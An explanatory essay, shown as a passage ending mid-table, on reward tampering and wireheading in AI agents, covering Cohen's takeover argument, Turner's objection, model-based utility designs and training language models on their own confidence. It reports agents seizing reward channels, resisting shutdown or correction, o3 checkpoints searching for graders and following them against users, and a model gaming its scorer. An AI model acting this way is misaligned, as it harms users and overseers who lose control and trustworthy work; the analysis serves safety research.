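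Assumption 2, on weighing the value of information, doesn't imply that an agent will test everything. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares about only its next five rewards, testing them isn't worthwhile. Cohen also designed a counterexample, a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among its reasonably plausible models of the world. For any radically new plan, some model will predict a bad result, so the agent avoids such plans. He thinks ordinary progress in the field is unlikely to produce such an agent by accident.

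The argument depends heavily on Assumption 3, which concerns built-in bias, and Cohen agrees that this assumption fails for some systems. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and rewards me when it records a win," so the program would give the longer hypothesis almost no weight. But an agent that regularly works with computers and cameras already needs a detailed model of them, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

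The presenters of Hear This Idea suggested holding up the piece of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that telling the agent requires another signal, perhaps a second button. The proximal hypothesis can then still fit the feedback by becoming "reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the second button". Each such change complicates the proximal hypothesis but leaves the distal one the same. Cohen thinks enough of these changes might conceivably produce the bias that designers want, and would like to see people investigate.

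Assumption 4, that testing requires little sacrifice, fails for an agent with a short horizon, because an experiment takes up much of the time it cares about. It also fails for an agent that knows it has received its last reward. No test can then distinguish the hypotheses, because they differ only in the rewards they predict, and no more will arrive. Cohen recognised this case only after the original paper. He expects such an agent to give weight to both hypotheses and, if it is capable enough, to satisfy both. It would devote resources both to keeping a 1 in front of the camera and to raising the number on the box.

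The agent's evidence is ambiguous even without the last two assumptions, but they make the ambiguity catastrophic. An agent that is convinced of the proximal hypothesis and has a long horizon gains from anything that makes its reward slightly more secure. In Cohen's example, such an agent would be justified in building a defence system against comets to raise the chance of maximum reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. People who want to switch the agent off threaten its reward, and people who want to grow food compete with it for energy. Assumption 5 implies that a route to taking control probably exists, and Assumption 6 implies that the agent would win. To break Assumption 5, Cohen proposes shutting the agent and its human operator in a sealed room and making the agent care only about rewards it receives before the door opens.

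### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimisation target, meaning that training doesn't usually produce an agent that values reward primarily and for its own sake. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, but only as a secondary motive. The argument mainly concerns policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a network to make whatever computation preceded a reward more likely to recur. On this account, reward shapes the agent as a chisel shapes wood, but doesn't automatically become the agent's goal.

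Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. As the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes it. If it pressed the button itself, it would turn into a robot that presses buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. If the robot already cares about putting rubbish in the bin, it therefore has a reason not to press the button.

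Turner questions the argument that training should select for agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. In Turner's view, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot always works in a blue room, training favours "seek blue walls" just as much, yet nobody expects that result. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people consciously try to maximise the number of their descendants. Cohen considers evolution a slow and crude optimiser. People invented sperm banks too recently for it to respond, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can try out policies on situations that haven't happened yet.

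*Satisfied, Not Solving* is some evidence against a strong form of Turner's claim, since its PPO agents did learn to wirehead. But Turner accepts that agents will learn to press the reward button if they stumble on it early in training, and advises keeping it out of reach until they can understand what pressing it would do. Turner disputes the idea that an agent would seek out the button on its own after learning to care about something else.

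A participant in the online discussion of Cohen's argument gave the example of a monk who can hypothesize that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and that taking them would shift his goals towards getting more narcotics. He declines them for that reason. So an agent can form excellent hypotheses about where reward comes from, as Assumption 1 requires, without making reward its goal.

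Cohen replied that Assumption 1 concerns what the agent *will* do, not only what it can do. Because how the environment works includes how it produces reward, the agent will deliberately model where reward comes from, and Cohen regretted not making this clearer. He added that an agent that refines its idea of success by watching its reward, and then pursues success, is deliberately optimising reward, whatever its deeper motives. Similarly, we could predict what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to walk into the White House even if we didn't know why he wanted to.

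The objector answered that the monk *does* model where reward comes from and still doesn't seek it. Another participant pointed out that a person playing a video game usually doesn't want points gained by cheating. That player behaves like a reward maximiser only if "reward" means the score they would have had without cheating.

This seems to me the better side of the exchange.

Snowden's motives are irrelevant because he would meet the same guards whatever his motives were. A player who wants to win and one who wants a high score also act alike until somebody offers them a way to change the score. Cohen's argument is about what the agent does at that point, so it has to consider the agent's motives.

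Cohen also replies that people aren't pure reinforcement learners. Evolution gave them instincts directly, and these may explain why they mostly don't pursue pleasure regardless of the consequences, so the monk is weak evidence about a system that got all its goals from reward. He adds that part of the dispute is verbal. He describes a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning, while someone else may say that it just wants to win, and he takes these to be the same claim. Both sides can then agree that some agents care about the task and others about the reward signal, but they disagree about how strongly training favours the first kind, which is the subject of Assumption 3.

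### Reward as value and reward as evidence

A reward can play two roles. It is *constitutive* if the reward itself is what the agent is trying to get, and *evidential* if it only indicates how much there is of something else that the agent is trying to get. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent learns to estimate its future reward, is constitutive. The observed reward is both the data and the thing estimated. In an evidential design, the agent might instead maximise a hidden value $\theta$ and treat each reward as a noisy reading of it:

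$$r = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

An agent like this gains nothing by forcing $r$ upwards. It would only be spoiling its own instrument.

This view changes the result of the apricot example. A fuller version of the "apricot" hypothesis is that the person wants apricots and reports them with a button that anything can press. Like "signal", this version predicts with a probability of about 1 that a reward will arrive when the agent presses the button over an empty plate. The test therefore no longer favours either hypothesis, and the probability of "signal" stays at 0.1. The figure of 0.92 depended on a version of "apricot" that did not allow for false reports.

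Cohen's agent can't use the fuller hypothesis. It learns how its actions lead to reward and chooses those that lead to the most, and a model in which anything can press the button predicts plenty of reward from pressing it. So although Cohen and colleagues describe reward as information about a goal, their agent acts as if reward were the goal itself. An evidential agent, which treats reward as evidence about the goal, avoids this only if it starts with some idea of which button presses are informative. It can't get that idea from rewards, for the same reason that rewards couldn't separate the two hypotheses.

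Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that treats the reward signal as evidence for learning a utility function. To prevent wireheading, they also constrain the agent's actions. The constraint is stated in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list every action that would count as tampering.

An evidential agent may still have a reason to interfere if its actions can influence what it will learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* mentions an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a password but benefits when the user enters it correctly, so it has an incentive to give the user the password. The paper calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent can't manipulate it at all, and shows that learning a reward function then resembles ordinary Bayesian updating, in which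 the agent can gather evidence but can't choose what the evidence will support.

### Language-model agents and the six assumptions

Unlike Cohen's idealised agent, language-model agents have a second source of information about their goal, the written request. They also begin reinforcement learning already knowing a great deal from text, including what an apricot is and why people want apricots on plates. But the same texts describe rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. Turner now accepts that this weakens one of his original arguments, that early in training an agent would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system that would choose reward without the task over the task without reward.

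There is good evidence that some models form hypotheses about what earns reward, as Assumption 1 requires. In March 2026, OpenAI described a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. As this training went on, the model reasoned about a wider range of things the environment might be rewarding, and it more often searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. Longer reasoning didn't explain the change, since in at least one test environment the share of attempts with such reasoning rose while the length stayed roughly constant.

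Searching for a grader also suggests that models partly meet Assumption 2, because they are trying to learn something useful about reward. But the search falls short of the deliberate experiment with the piece of paper, and it is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about outside oversight or feedback in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations, counting only reasoning the model wrote down. In one test environment, the rate fell from 54.9% late in this training to 2.7% in the released model, but OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking this way or stopped writing it down.

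For Assumption 3, the most direct evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing authority, the measure is

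$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A large positive gap means that the model's code follows the grader when the two disagree. In o3 checkpoints from before safety training, this gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed near zero. In a separate example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model returned 4 after a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

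These results are evidence against a strong built-in bias towards the intended outcome, at least in models at that stage of training. They don't show that the models want the signal for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might follow the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Following a grader's preferences is also less extreme than taking over the reward channel. In the apricot task, it would mean serving whatever the person with the button will accept, an aim somewhere between wanting apricots and wanting the circuit closed.

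Assumption 4 mostly fails once a model is in use. Training has usually ended by then, so the model receives no further reward and can't test a hypothesis about reward by tampering and seeing what it gets. It can do this during training if the environment allows it, and the habits it forms there may persist. Cohen also points out that other observations can take over the role of reward. For example, an assistant that has learned to aim at hearing "perfect, that's great" could in principle tamper with the microphone.

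An agent with access to a computer has a rich enough set of actions to edit a test file or look for a grading script, so small-scale tampering may be possible. Assumption 5 is about much larger achievements, and Assumption 6 fails for now because developers can still switch off, retrain or withdraw their agents. Cohen doubts that his argument yields even a smaller catastrophe under those conditions, since an agent that did something visibly bad would lose its future rewards, but the risk of losing rewards gives an agent no reason to avoid tampering that nobody notices.

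## Goals defined over the agent's own model of the world

An agent that chooses plans by the signals it expects to receive has a reason to tamper with those signals. The main theoretical alternative is an agent that chooses plans by the states of the world it expects them to bring about. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) illustrates this with Hibbard's dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them he believes they are resting. He wants them to be happy, and he uses his mental model of the house, rather than anything he currently sees or hears, to judge that they are. He built that model from past observations, but he cares about the dogs themselves, so he would try to avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

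At time $k$, the two kinds of agent maximise different quantities:

$$\text{signals: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t>k} r_t\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{states: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t>k} u_k(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $s_t$ is the state of the world at that time. The utility function $u_k$ is the agent's current rule for scoring how good a state is. The agent applies this rule even to future times when it might have a different one.

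Suppose the apricot agent plans ten steps ahead. Serving an apricot takes three steps, so the apricot is on the plate for the other seven. A delusion box, which rewrites the agent's inputs, would give it a reward signal at all ten steps. The agent that counts signals prefers the box, which scores 10, to serving, which scores 7. The agent that counts states, with a $u_k$ of 1 whenever an apricot is on the plate, prefers serving, because it scores 7 and the box scores 0. This agent can predict that the box would convince it there was an apricot, but that belief adds nothing to the score.

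### Which incentive disappears

The second formula uses the agent's current scoring rule instead of whatever number the agent receives later, and it applies that rule to states instead of observations.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the first change by imagining that engineers build the reward button into the agent, as a box that works out what rewards people would want to give. The box might even punish attempts to modify it. An agent that aims for a high output from the box still has a reason to take it over. But if the agent instead uses the box to score the predicted outcome of each plan, a plan to take over the box gets a low score. Daniel Dewey calls this second kind of agent an observation-utility maximiser. Demski and Garrabrant write that a reward-seeking agent will work against every attempt to stop it from wireheading, but that "the problem vanishes" with this change.

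That is true of tampering with the scoring rule, but not of tampering with the rule's inputs. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a fixed rule of its own and still used the delusion box, because the rule scored observations. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) acknowledges this with the example of a bridge-building agent. If its rule recognises bridges from camera images, the agent has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera.

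*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to separate the two kinds of tampering. An arrow in these diagrams means that one thing can affect another. The diagram below applies this method to the apricot task. Square brackets mark the agent's decision, and angle brackets mark what the agent maximises.

```
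[action] ---> plate ---> picture ---> <reward>
    |                       ^            ^
    +---> camera -----------+            |
    |                                    |
    +---> reward function ---------------+
```

An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has that reason. This diagram has three paths, and the designer wants the agent to use the one through the plate. The agent could also use the other two, by holding a photograph of an apricot in front of the camera or by rewriting the reward function, the program that turns pictures into rewards.

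The agent could instead score its plans with the reward function it has when it decides. No action can change what that function was at that moment, so the agent can't raise its score by altering its reward function. It can still do so by interfering with the camera, because the function takes the camera's pictures as input.

Everitt and colleagues call this design current-reward-function optimisation and illustrate it with a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake, and the user corrects it if the agent steps on the user's square. Other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by setting both to +1 and collecting everything, while an agent that uses its current reward function leaves the switches alone.

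Whether that agent also lets the user correct it depends on how it thinks about its own future. If it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it walks around the user to prevent the correction. If it plans as though it will always have its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user. This second agent accepts correction but doesn't prepare for it, so it could push the diamonds out of reach while it still wants rocks. The results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might change the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

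### Hibbard's model-based utility

To remove the path through the camera, the score must depend on the plate itself. But the agent never has access to the plate, only to a history $h$ of its actions and observations. Hibbard therefore computes utility in two steps. The agent first finds the program $q_0$ that best explains its history, with a preference for short programs. That program has internal states $z$, which stand for things the agent doesn't directly observe, such as where the dogs are. The agent then averages its utility over the internal states, weighted by how probable its history makes them:

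$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Hibbard tests this in an environment with three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them and earns utility whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a delusion box. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of the visible variables has a 1% chance at each step of taking the opposite value. The hidden variable always copies the value this visible variable had one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching guesses right every time. An agent in the box can't see the deviations and has to extrapolate, so its guesses become less accurate. Under these rules, it would be right only about 66% of the time after 100 steps in the box, and eventually no more often than a coin toss. Hibbard proves that the agent chooses not to use the box.

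The agent declines to enter the box because it needs the information. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would have no reason to enter the box or to stay out. Hibbard also acknowledges that the argument rests on examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same proposal under the name "belief-based rewards". In another version of their grid world, the agent can tape small pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Tracking the real diamonds still helps a model trained to predict future observations, because the pictures can come off, and what the agent sees then depends on where the real diamonds are. A reward function based on the agent's beliefs can therefore reward real diamonds. But if the function misinterprets a belief state, the agent can earn reward by getting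 into that state.

### Who writes the utility function

A designer has to define $u$ before the agent has learned the model that $u$ is about. For chess this is easy, because the designer can program the whole model in advance. For the physical world, Hibbard proposes that the designer write a specification that the agent later matches to something in its model. For example, the utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the specification would identify him by name, address and photographs. The specification might match several things in the learned model, or it might match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

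The agent could instead learn $u$ from examples. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers an agent that learns a model of the world purely by trying to predict well, and separately learns a classifier that labels states of the model by whether somebody has built a bridge. If the agent thinks of a new way to fool its camera, the classifier should reject the plan because the plan doesn't involve building a bridge. If the agent later revises its understanding of physics, it can relearn the classifier from the original examples.

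This approach is weak because people have to label those examples. The hypothesis that "bridge" means "what people labelled as a bridge in this training set" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. Extra examples of trickery can't fix this, because nobody can label the same example both positive and negative. Cohen's magic-box example has the same ambiguity, so moving the goal from the agent's inputs into its model doesn't by itself remove it. Demski suggests asking people to classify imaginary cases, including worlds in which nobody is labelling bridges, but someone would first have to translate the agent's model into terms that people understand.

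*The Pointers Problem* raises a difficulty that would remain even if people knew exactly what they valued. Their values refer to things in their own model of the world, and some of those things may not exist. A person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. An AI that uses this person's model will make bad predictions about the world, but a more accurate model may contain nothing for the person's value to refer to. Trees are easier because they are a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tells you something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model would probably notice them. Apricots and database rows are presumably more like trees than like ghosts, but this is less clear for a goal such as "a fair settlement".

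Even if the agent correctly learns that it should give people what they want, it might find it easier to change what they want. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An observation-utility agent could have a reason to hand out the drug.

### Desires edited by reward

The reward signal itself could produce the utility function. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, imagines an agent that begins with a model of the world and no desires, along with a "little demon" that can edit its desires. Whenever something brings more or less reward than the agent's desire for it would suggest, the demon adjusts the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as giving credit to whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

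The system as a whole is a reward maximiser, but the part that makes plans tries to get the things it has come to desire. It could come to desire reward itself, if it has a concept of its own reward. Byrnes gives two reasons why this might not happen. First, the learning process may give most credit to whatever came slightly before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself arrives too late for that. Second, the first desire that predicts a reward well tends to stay. A child learns that eating sweets is rewarding, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. By then the reward is no longer a surprise, so there is no error to learn from, and the person goes on wanting sweets rather than brain signals. However, learning may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts, which could make wireheading more attractive.

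Byrnes expects at most a weak drive towards reward that competes with other desires. For agents that plan with a model, this provides a mechanism for Turner's view that reward usually isn't what an agent ends up wanting. But the designers would find it hard to check whether the demon had produced the desires they intended, and an agent that understood its situation would by default want to sabotage the demon to protect its present desires, much as the rock-collecting agent walks around the user.

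### Plans that work only in the model

Even an agent with exactly the right $u$ applies it to its own predictions, so the design requires an accurate model, as Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). He gives the example that if he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He considers such failures much simpler than wireheading.

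*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* argues that stronger search makes errors in the model matter more. When two strong chess programs play each other, each sometimes estimates that it is slightly ahead. Each steers towards positions it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions on which their estimates disagree. Similarly, an agent that searches very thoroughly may find a solution that works in its model but not in the world.

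A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans. Their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent's errors in estimating them are independent and follow the same distribution. Its estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan looks as if it is worth about $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$. But only half the variance in the estimates comes from the plans' true values, so on average only half of that is real:

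$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value of the chosen plan}] = \frac{1}{1+1} \times 3.55 \approx 1.77$$

An agent with a perfect model would have got 2.51. The agent's errors average zero over all the plans, but because it picks the plan with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overrated, an effect called the optimiser's curse. Searching more plans widens the gap between the chosen plan's estimated and actual value. With 10,000 plans, the estimate is about 5.4 and the actual value is about 2.7.

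The extra search was still worthwhile in that example, since 2.7 is more than 1.8. The agent could also avoid being disappointed by halving all its estimates, though it would choose the same plan. Search becomes harmful when the model is usually right but occasionally very wrong. Suppose the agent judges 99% of plans perfectly, and the other 1% look worth 10 but are worth nothing. An agent that considers 10 plans gets about 1.4 on average, because it usually doesn't find a bad one. An agent that considers 1,000 plans almost certainly finds a bad one, chooses it, and gets nothing. Using a delusion box would be a plan like this if the agent's model mistook it for a way of making apricots, and a goal about real apricots would not protect the agent from it.

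### When contact with the world corrects the model

People also have poor models of the world, and they still get things done. A commenter on *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* gives the example of companies that reduce their tax bills without a perfect model of the tax system. They predict, try things, and learn from what happens. In the calculation above, an agent that could try all 100 plans and observe their true values would do as well as one with a perfect model. Another commenter adds that an agent that knows where it is uncertain can plan for this by starting with an experiment or preparing a backup plan.

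This is a good reply for most everyday tasks. A coding agent that is wrong about how a library works, for example, will usually get an error message within seconds. But the agent and anything else that matters must survive the trial, which rules out testing the supposed hair dryer. The agent also has to see the result. If a booking tool confirms a reservation that the database never saved, nothing prompts the agent to correct the error.

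The agent must also be willing to correct its model, and the article argues that it may not be. An agent uses its current model to decide whether to change that model. Suppose the designers train an agent to predict that forbidden behaviour, such as deceiving people, always leads to a terrible outcome. The agent has enough data to work out that this prediction is false, and considers correcting it. But it predicts that a corrected version of itself would do forbidden things and, under its current model, that these would lead to the terrible outcome, so it leaves the model as it is.

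Everitt and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their diagrams. An agent that is rewarded according to its beliefs, and that takes future changes to itself into account, may have a reason to preserve its predictive model, since a new model could change how the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs. An agent that plans as though its model will never change has no such reason. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related conflict inside a single agent, where one part tries to hold accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge the agent's performance. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first.

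### Causal identification and tampering avoidance

Arbital sketches two ways to train an agent whose goal is the apricot itself. The first, causal identification, treats the apricot as a hidden cause of the agent's sense data. The designers would identify this cause while the agent is passive and can't interfere with the signals. The agent would then have to keep pursuing the same cause once it could interfere. Statisticians have standard methods for reasoning about hidden causes, but Arbital offers no algorithm that meets both requirements.

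The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* studies a related problem in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. In this problem, scientists who can see only part of what happens want to distinguish observations caused by a glider from similar ones that arose by coincidence or in some other way. The eventual aim is to tell whether people appear safe because they are safe, or because sensors were tampered with or an AI is lying.

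The second approach is to teach the agent not to tamper. The designers repeatedly give the agent new abilities, each including an easier way to get reward without supplying an apricot. At first, the agent receives an additional signal whenever it uses a fake method. Later the designers turn that signal off and keep adding abilities, to see whether the agent has learned to avoid fakes in general. The agent must also get better at supplying apricots as its abilities grow, or it could pass the test by ceasing to learn. At some point it must also be able to interfere with the additional signal, because otherwise the test would depend on a sensor that nothing can corrupt.

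Eliezer Yudkowsky comments in the article that the second approach is much closer to something people could already try, but it may only train the agent not to interfere with its own signals. If someone else interfered with the reward button, he would have more confidence in an agent that had learned to identify the apricot as the cause.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a practical way for an agent to judge changes by its present values. When an agent receives a reward that its current reward model did not predict, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't. It scores both copies with the agent's present estimate of value and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated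 robot tasks, ordinary learners hacked the reward, while agents using this method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

The method needs some initial experience without any hacking. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected it in safe versions where the hack was impossible, which resembles the restricted training phase in Arbital's toy model. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the hack. One grid world also contained something like a delusion box, a bucket that made every square look like a watered tomato. The researchers gave the method a model of that world without the delusion to use for scoring, so the agent never had to work out that the tomatoes were still dry.

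## Training a model on its own confidence

An agent that scores plans with its own model of the world will misjudge them wherever that model is wrong, and the usual remedy is to correct the model with feedback from the world. Researchers have now trained language models without such feedback. In reinforcement learning from internal feedback, a model practises on questions without ever receiving the correct answers, and its only reward is a measure of its own certainty. The researchers apply the external standard, correctness, only when they test the model.

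### How Intuitor works

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method of this kind called Intuitor. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the probabilities are all equal, the model has no idea what comes next. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from equal, averaged over the whole answer. For an answer $o$ to a question $q$, it is

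$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $U$ is the uniform distribution, and $p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})$ is the model's distribution for token $i$ given everything before it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The formula does not use the correct answer. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the score is 0 when all four are equally likely, 0.43 when one has a probability of 70% and the other three split the rest equally, and 2.08 when one has 97% and the others again split the rest.

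Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question (seven, for the smaller models).
2. A program computes the self-certainty $u_i$ of each answer.
3. It subtracts the group's average from each $u_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

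If $u_i$ is instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same procedure is GRPO, a widely used way of training on correct answers. The two methods therefore differ only in $u_i$. Zhao and colleagues trained models both ways on competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Test | Before | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty |
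|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| | MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | 75.1% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| | MATH500 | 67.4% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 22.0% | 29.6% | 30.0% |

Training on self-certainty improved the small model's mathematics nearly as much as training on correct answers, and the large model's slightly more. Llama and OLMo models also improved. The most dramatic gain was Qwen2.5-1.5B's, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K in fewer than 60 updates. Before training, it answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense. It can hardly have learned arithmetic that quickly from its own certainty, so it must already have had most of the ability.

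The results depend on which model computes the score. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer, the model in training began, after about 100 updates, to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. When the model in training scored itself, so that the scorer changed as it learned, training stayed stable. However, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a model's preference reflects correctness. On a 7B model, tripling the learning rate turned early gains into losses.

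### How much of the gain is formatting

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use a closely related reward, the negative entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They tried this reward on five tests with six instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to follow requests.

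A model can lose marks just by putting its answer in the wrong place, so Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct formatting alone. Averaged over the five tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50.2% before training, 52.8% with the formatting reward and 57.7% with the entropy reward. Rewards assigned at random also brought it to 52.8%. Since neither the formatting reward nor the random rewards used the model's confidence, information about confidence apparently accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from the entropy reward.

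The biggest gain was on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where the score rose from 11% to 27%. AIME has only 30 problems, and the model had practised on the same 30, though without the answers. On GSM8K, the only test with separate practice questions, five of the six models gained about one percentage point or less. The sixth, a Mistral model that had started at 38%, gained eleven points.

### What happens as training continues

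Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared three internal signals: self-certainty, the entropy of each prediction, and the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding any of the three lowers the model's entropy. In most of their experiments, accuracy rose for about 20 updates and then fell. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 updates, then fell to 45.4% by update 80.

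Even the early rise in the model's score came mostly from better formatting. Zhang and colleagues counted the correct answers among 496, both with and without the required format. At the start, 291 were correct, but 31 of those were in the wrong format. After 20 updates, 289 were correct and only one of those was in the wrong format, so the score had gone up while the model's ability to solve the problems had, if anything, gone down slightly. After 40 updates, 261 were correct. (The paper gives this total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261.)

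Their explanation is that falling entropy first corrects underconfidence and then causes overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" tend to appear where entropy is high and the reasoning could go several ways. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B would sometimes find the right answer and then keep rechecking it until it ran out of space. A moderate fall in entropy stopped this. By update 80, the model was making mistakes and no longer going back to check for them. In one polynomial problem, it had to add $5x + 7x - 12x - 8x - 5x$, wrote $-5x$ instead of $-13x$, and gave that as its final answer.

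This would also explain why an instruction-tuned model did not improve. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started with less than half the entropy of its base version (the model before instruction tuning), and training on self-certainty lowered its MATH500 score from 63.6% to 49.6%. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of the two versions in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved substantially, but a blend with 20%, which had lower entropy, hardly improved.

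Prabhudesai and colleagues found gains in all six of their instruction-tuned models, so low starting entropy can't be the full explanation. The models mostly trained on the test questions themselves, which matters. Zhang and colleagues also found exceptions, including a Qwen model specialised in mathematics that was still well above its starting score at update 80 with all three signals.

The decline is steeper in programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, which shares two authors with Intuitor, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. With one of the internal rewards, the model peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, when the model trained on real test results was still below the 15.4% it scored at update 100. But with every internal reward, scores then levelled off or declined, and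 the model trained on self-certainty was down to 9.3% by update 200. The models trained on internal rewards had learned to write shorter answers, which shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer, while the model trained on real tests still wrote about 5,300.

Someone could stop training when accuracy peaks, but they would need the correct answers to identify that point, because the model's confidence keeps rising both before and after it.

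### Ten questions

A small example shows why training a model on its own confidence can help at first. Suppose a model answers each of seven questions correctly 60% of the time. On each of three others, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its accuracy is $(7 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.3)/10 = 51\%$.

Now reward the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, a method known as majority voting. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to $p$, the probability of the majority answer. If one round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

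$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training resists change. The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor each round, whether it is right or wrong. If that factor is 2, the ten questions go as follows.

| | Correct on the seven | Correct on the three | Overall accuracy | Average share of the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
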